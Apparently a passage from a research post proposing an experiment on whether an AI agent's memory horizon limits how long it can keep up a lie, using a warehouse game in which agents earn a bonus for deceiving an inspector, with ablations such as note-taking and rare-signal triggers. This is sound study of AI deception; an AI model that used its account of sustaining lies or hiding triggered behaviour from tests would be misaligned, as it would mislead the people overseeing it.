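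*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) trains classifiers to predict deception from an agent's internal state before the agent decides whether to report a problem honestly. It uses 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them deceptive. A memory horizon, by contrast, would at most show which lies the agent could keep up.

### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test needs a task in which lying pays only if the agent remembers its earlier statement. Suppose an agent works in a simulated warehouse and an inspector asks which of eight bays holds a crate. The agent sees the true bay. It also sees, only at this moment, a randomly chosen false bay that earns a bonus if the inspector believes it. After L steps of other work, the inspector asks again, and the true bay is still in view. The points are as follows:

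- true bay both times: 1 point;
- bonus bay both times: 3 points;
- anything else: a loss of 1 point.

An agent that always tells the truth needs no memory, because it can see the true bay. A liar has to recall the bonus bay. If it does so with probability q, its average score is

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

so lying beats honesty only if q is above one half. An agent that has forgotten the bonus bay can guess among the seven false ones, which gives it an average of −0.43. Because the bonus bay is random, a fixed lie in the weights doesn't help.

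More capable models tend to have longer useful memories, so comparing different models would confuse the effects of memory with those of general ability. A researcher could instead train copies of one network with memory limited to 16, 64 or 256 steps. The copies should perform equally well on unrelated tasks and in a version of the warehouse game where the inspector's second question repeats the agent's first answer. The researcher would then measure each agent's horizon on a separate task that involves no deception, such as reporting which bay a co-worker named some steps ago. Changing the bay the co-worker named and rerunning the episode would show whether the agent used that information.

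The researcher would then set the delay L to 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps. If the argument is right, an agent with a horizon of 64 steps can keep up its lie at 8 and 32, but its second answer will match the bonus bay only one time in seven at 128 and 512. The researcher needs to count attempted and successful lies separately. An agent trained at each delay should learn to stop lying when it can't remember, while a language model without that training may keep lying and contradict itself.

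Existing benchmarks offer ways to make the test harder to pass by accident. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ends a conversation with a question about a rule from a dozen turns earlier, shortly after introducing a similar case that invites the wrong answer. In the warehouse, a co-worker could mention another bay just before the second inspection. *PICon* (2026) questions an agent about an invented identity, asking for increasingly specific details, such as an employer, then a job title, then a manager's name. If the inspector asked for several linked details, guessing would be much less likely to work. *ATBench* (2026) builds safe and unsafe versions of an episode that share the same earlier history and differ only at the later step under test.

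A few changes to the game would test the premises separately:

| Change | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|
| Use the same bonus bay in every episode | Horizon no longer matters, because the lie can sit in the weights |
| Show the agent its first answer at the second inspection | Agents with short horizons can keep up the lie |
| Let the agent write notes | Lies can outlast the measured horizon |
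| Alter the agent's first answer in its history and rerun | The second answer follows the altered one, but only within the horizon |
| Make lying pay only after a rare signal early in the episode | Agents can use the signal only within their horizon, even if ordinary tests missed that use |

The study needs enough agents as well as enough episodes. If the true correlation between horizon and successful lying were 0.7, the researcher would need about 14 separately trained agents for an 80% chance of detecting it. With thousands of episodes from only three agents, the researcher could estimate each agent's rate of successful lying precisely but would have little evidence about whether horizon predicts that rate in general.

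If agents with no notes still recalled the bonus bay at delays beyond their measured horizons, either the measurement missed some of their internal memory or the warehouse itself stored the information. Clearing the agents' internal state just before the second inspection, while leaving the warehouse unchanged, would distinguish the two explanations.
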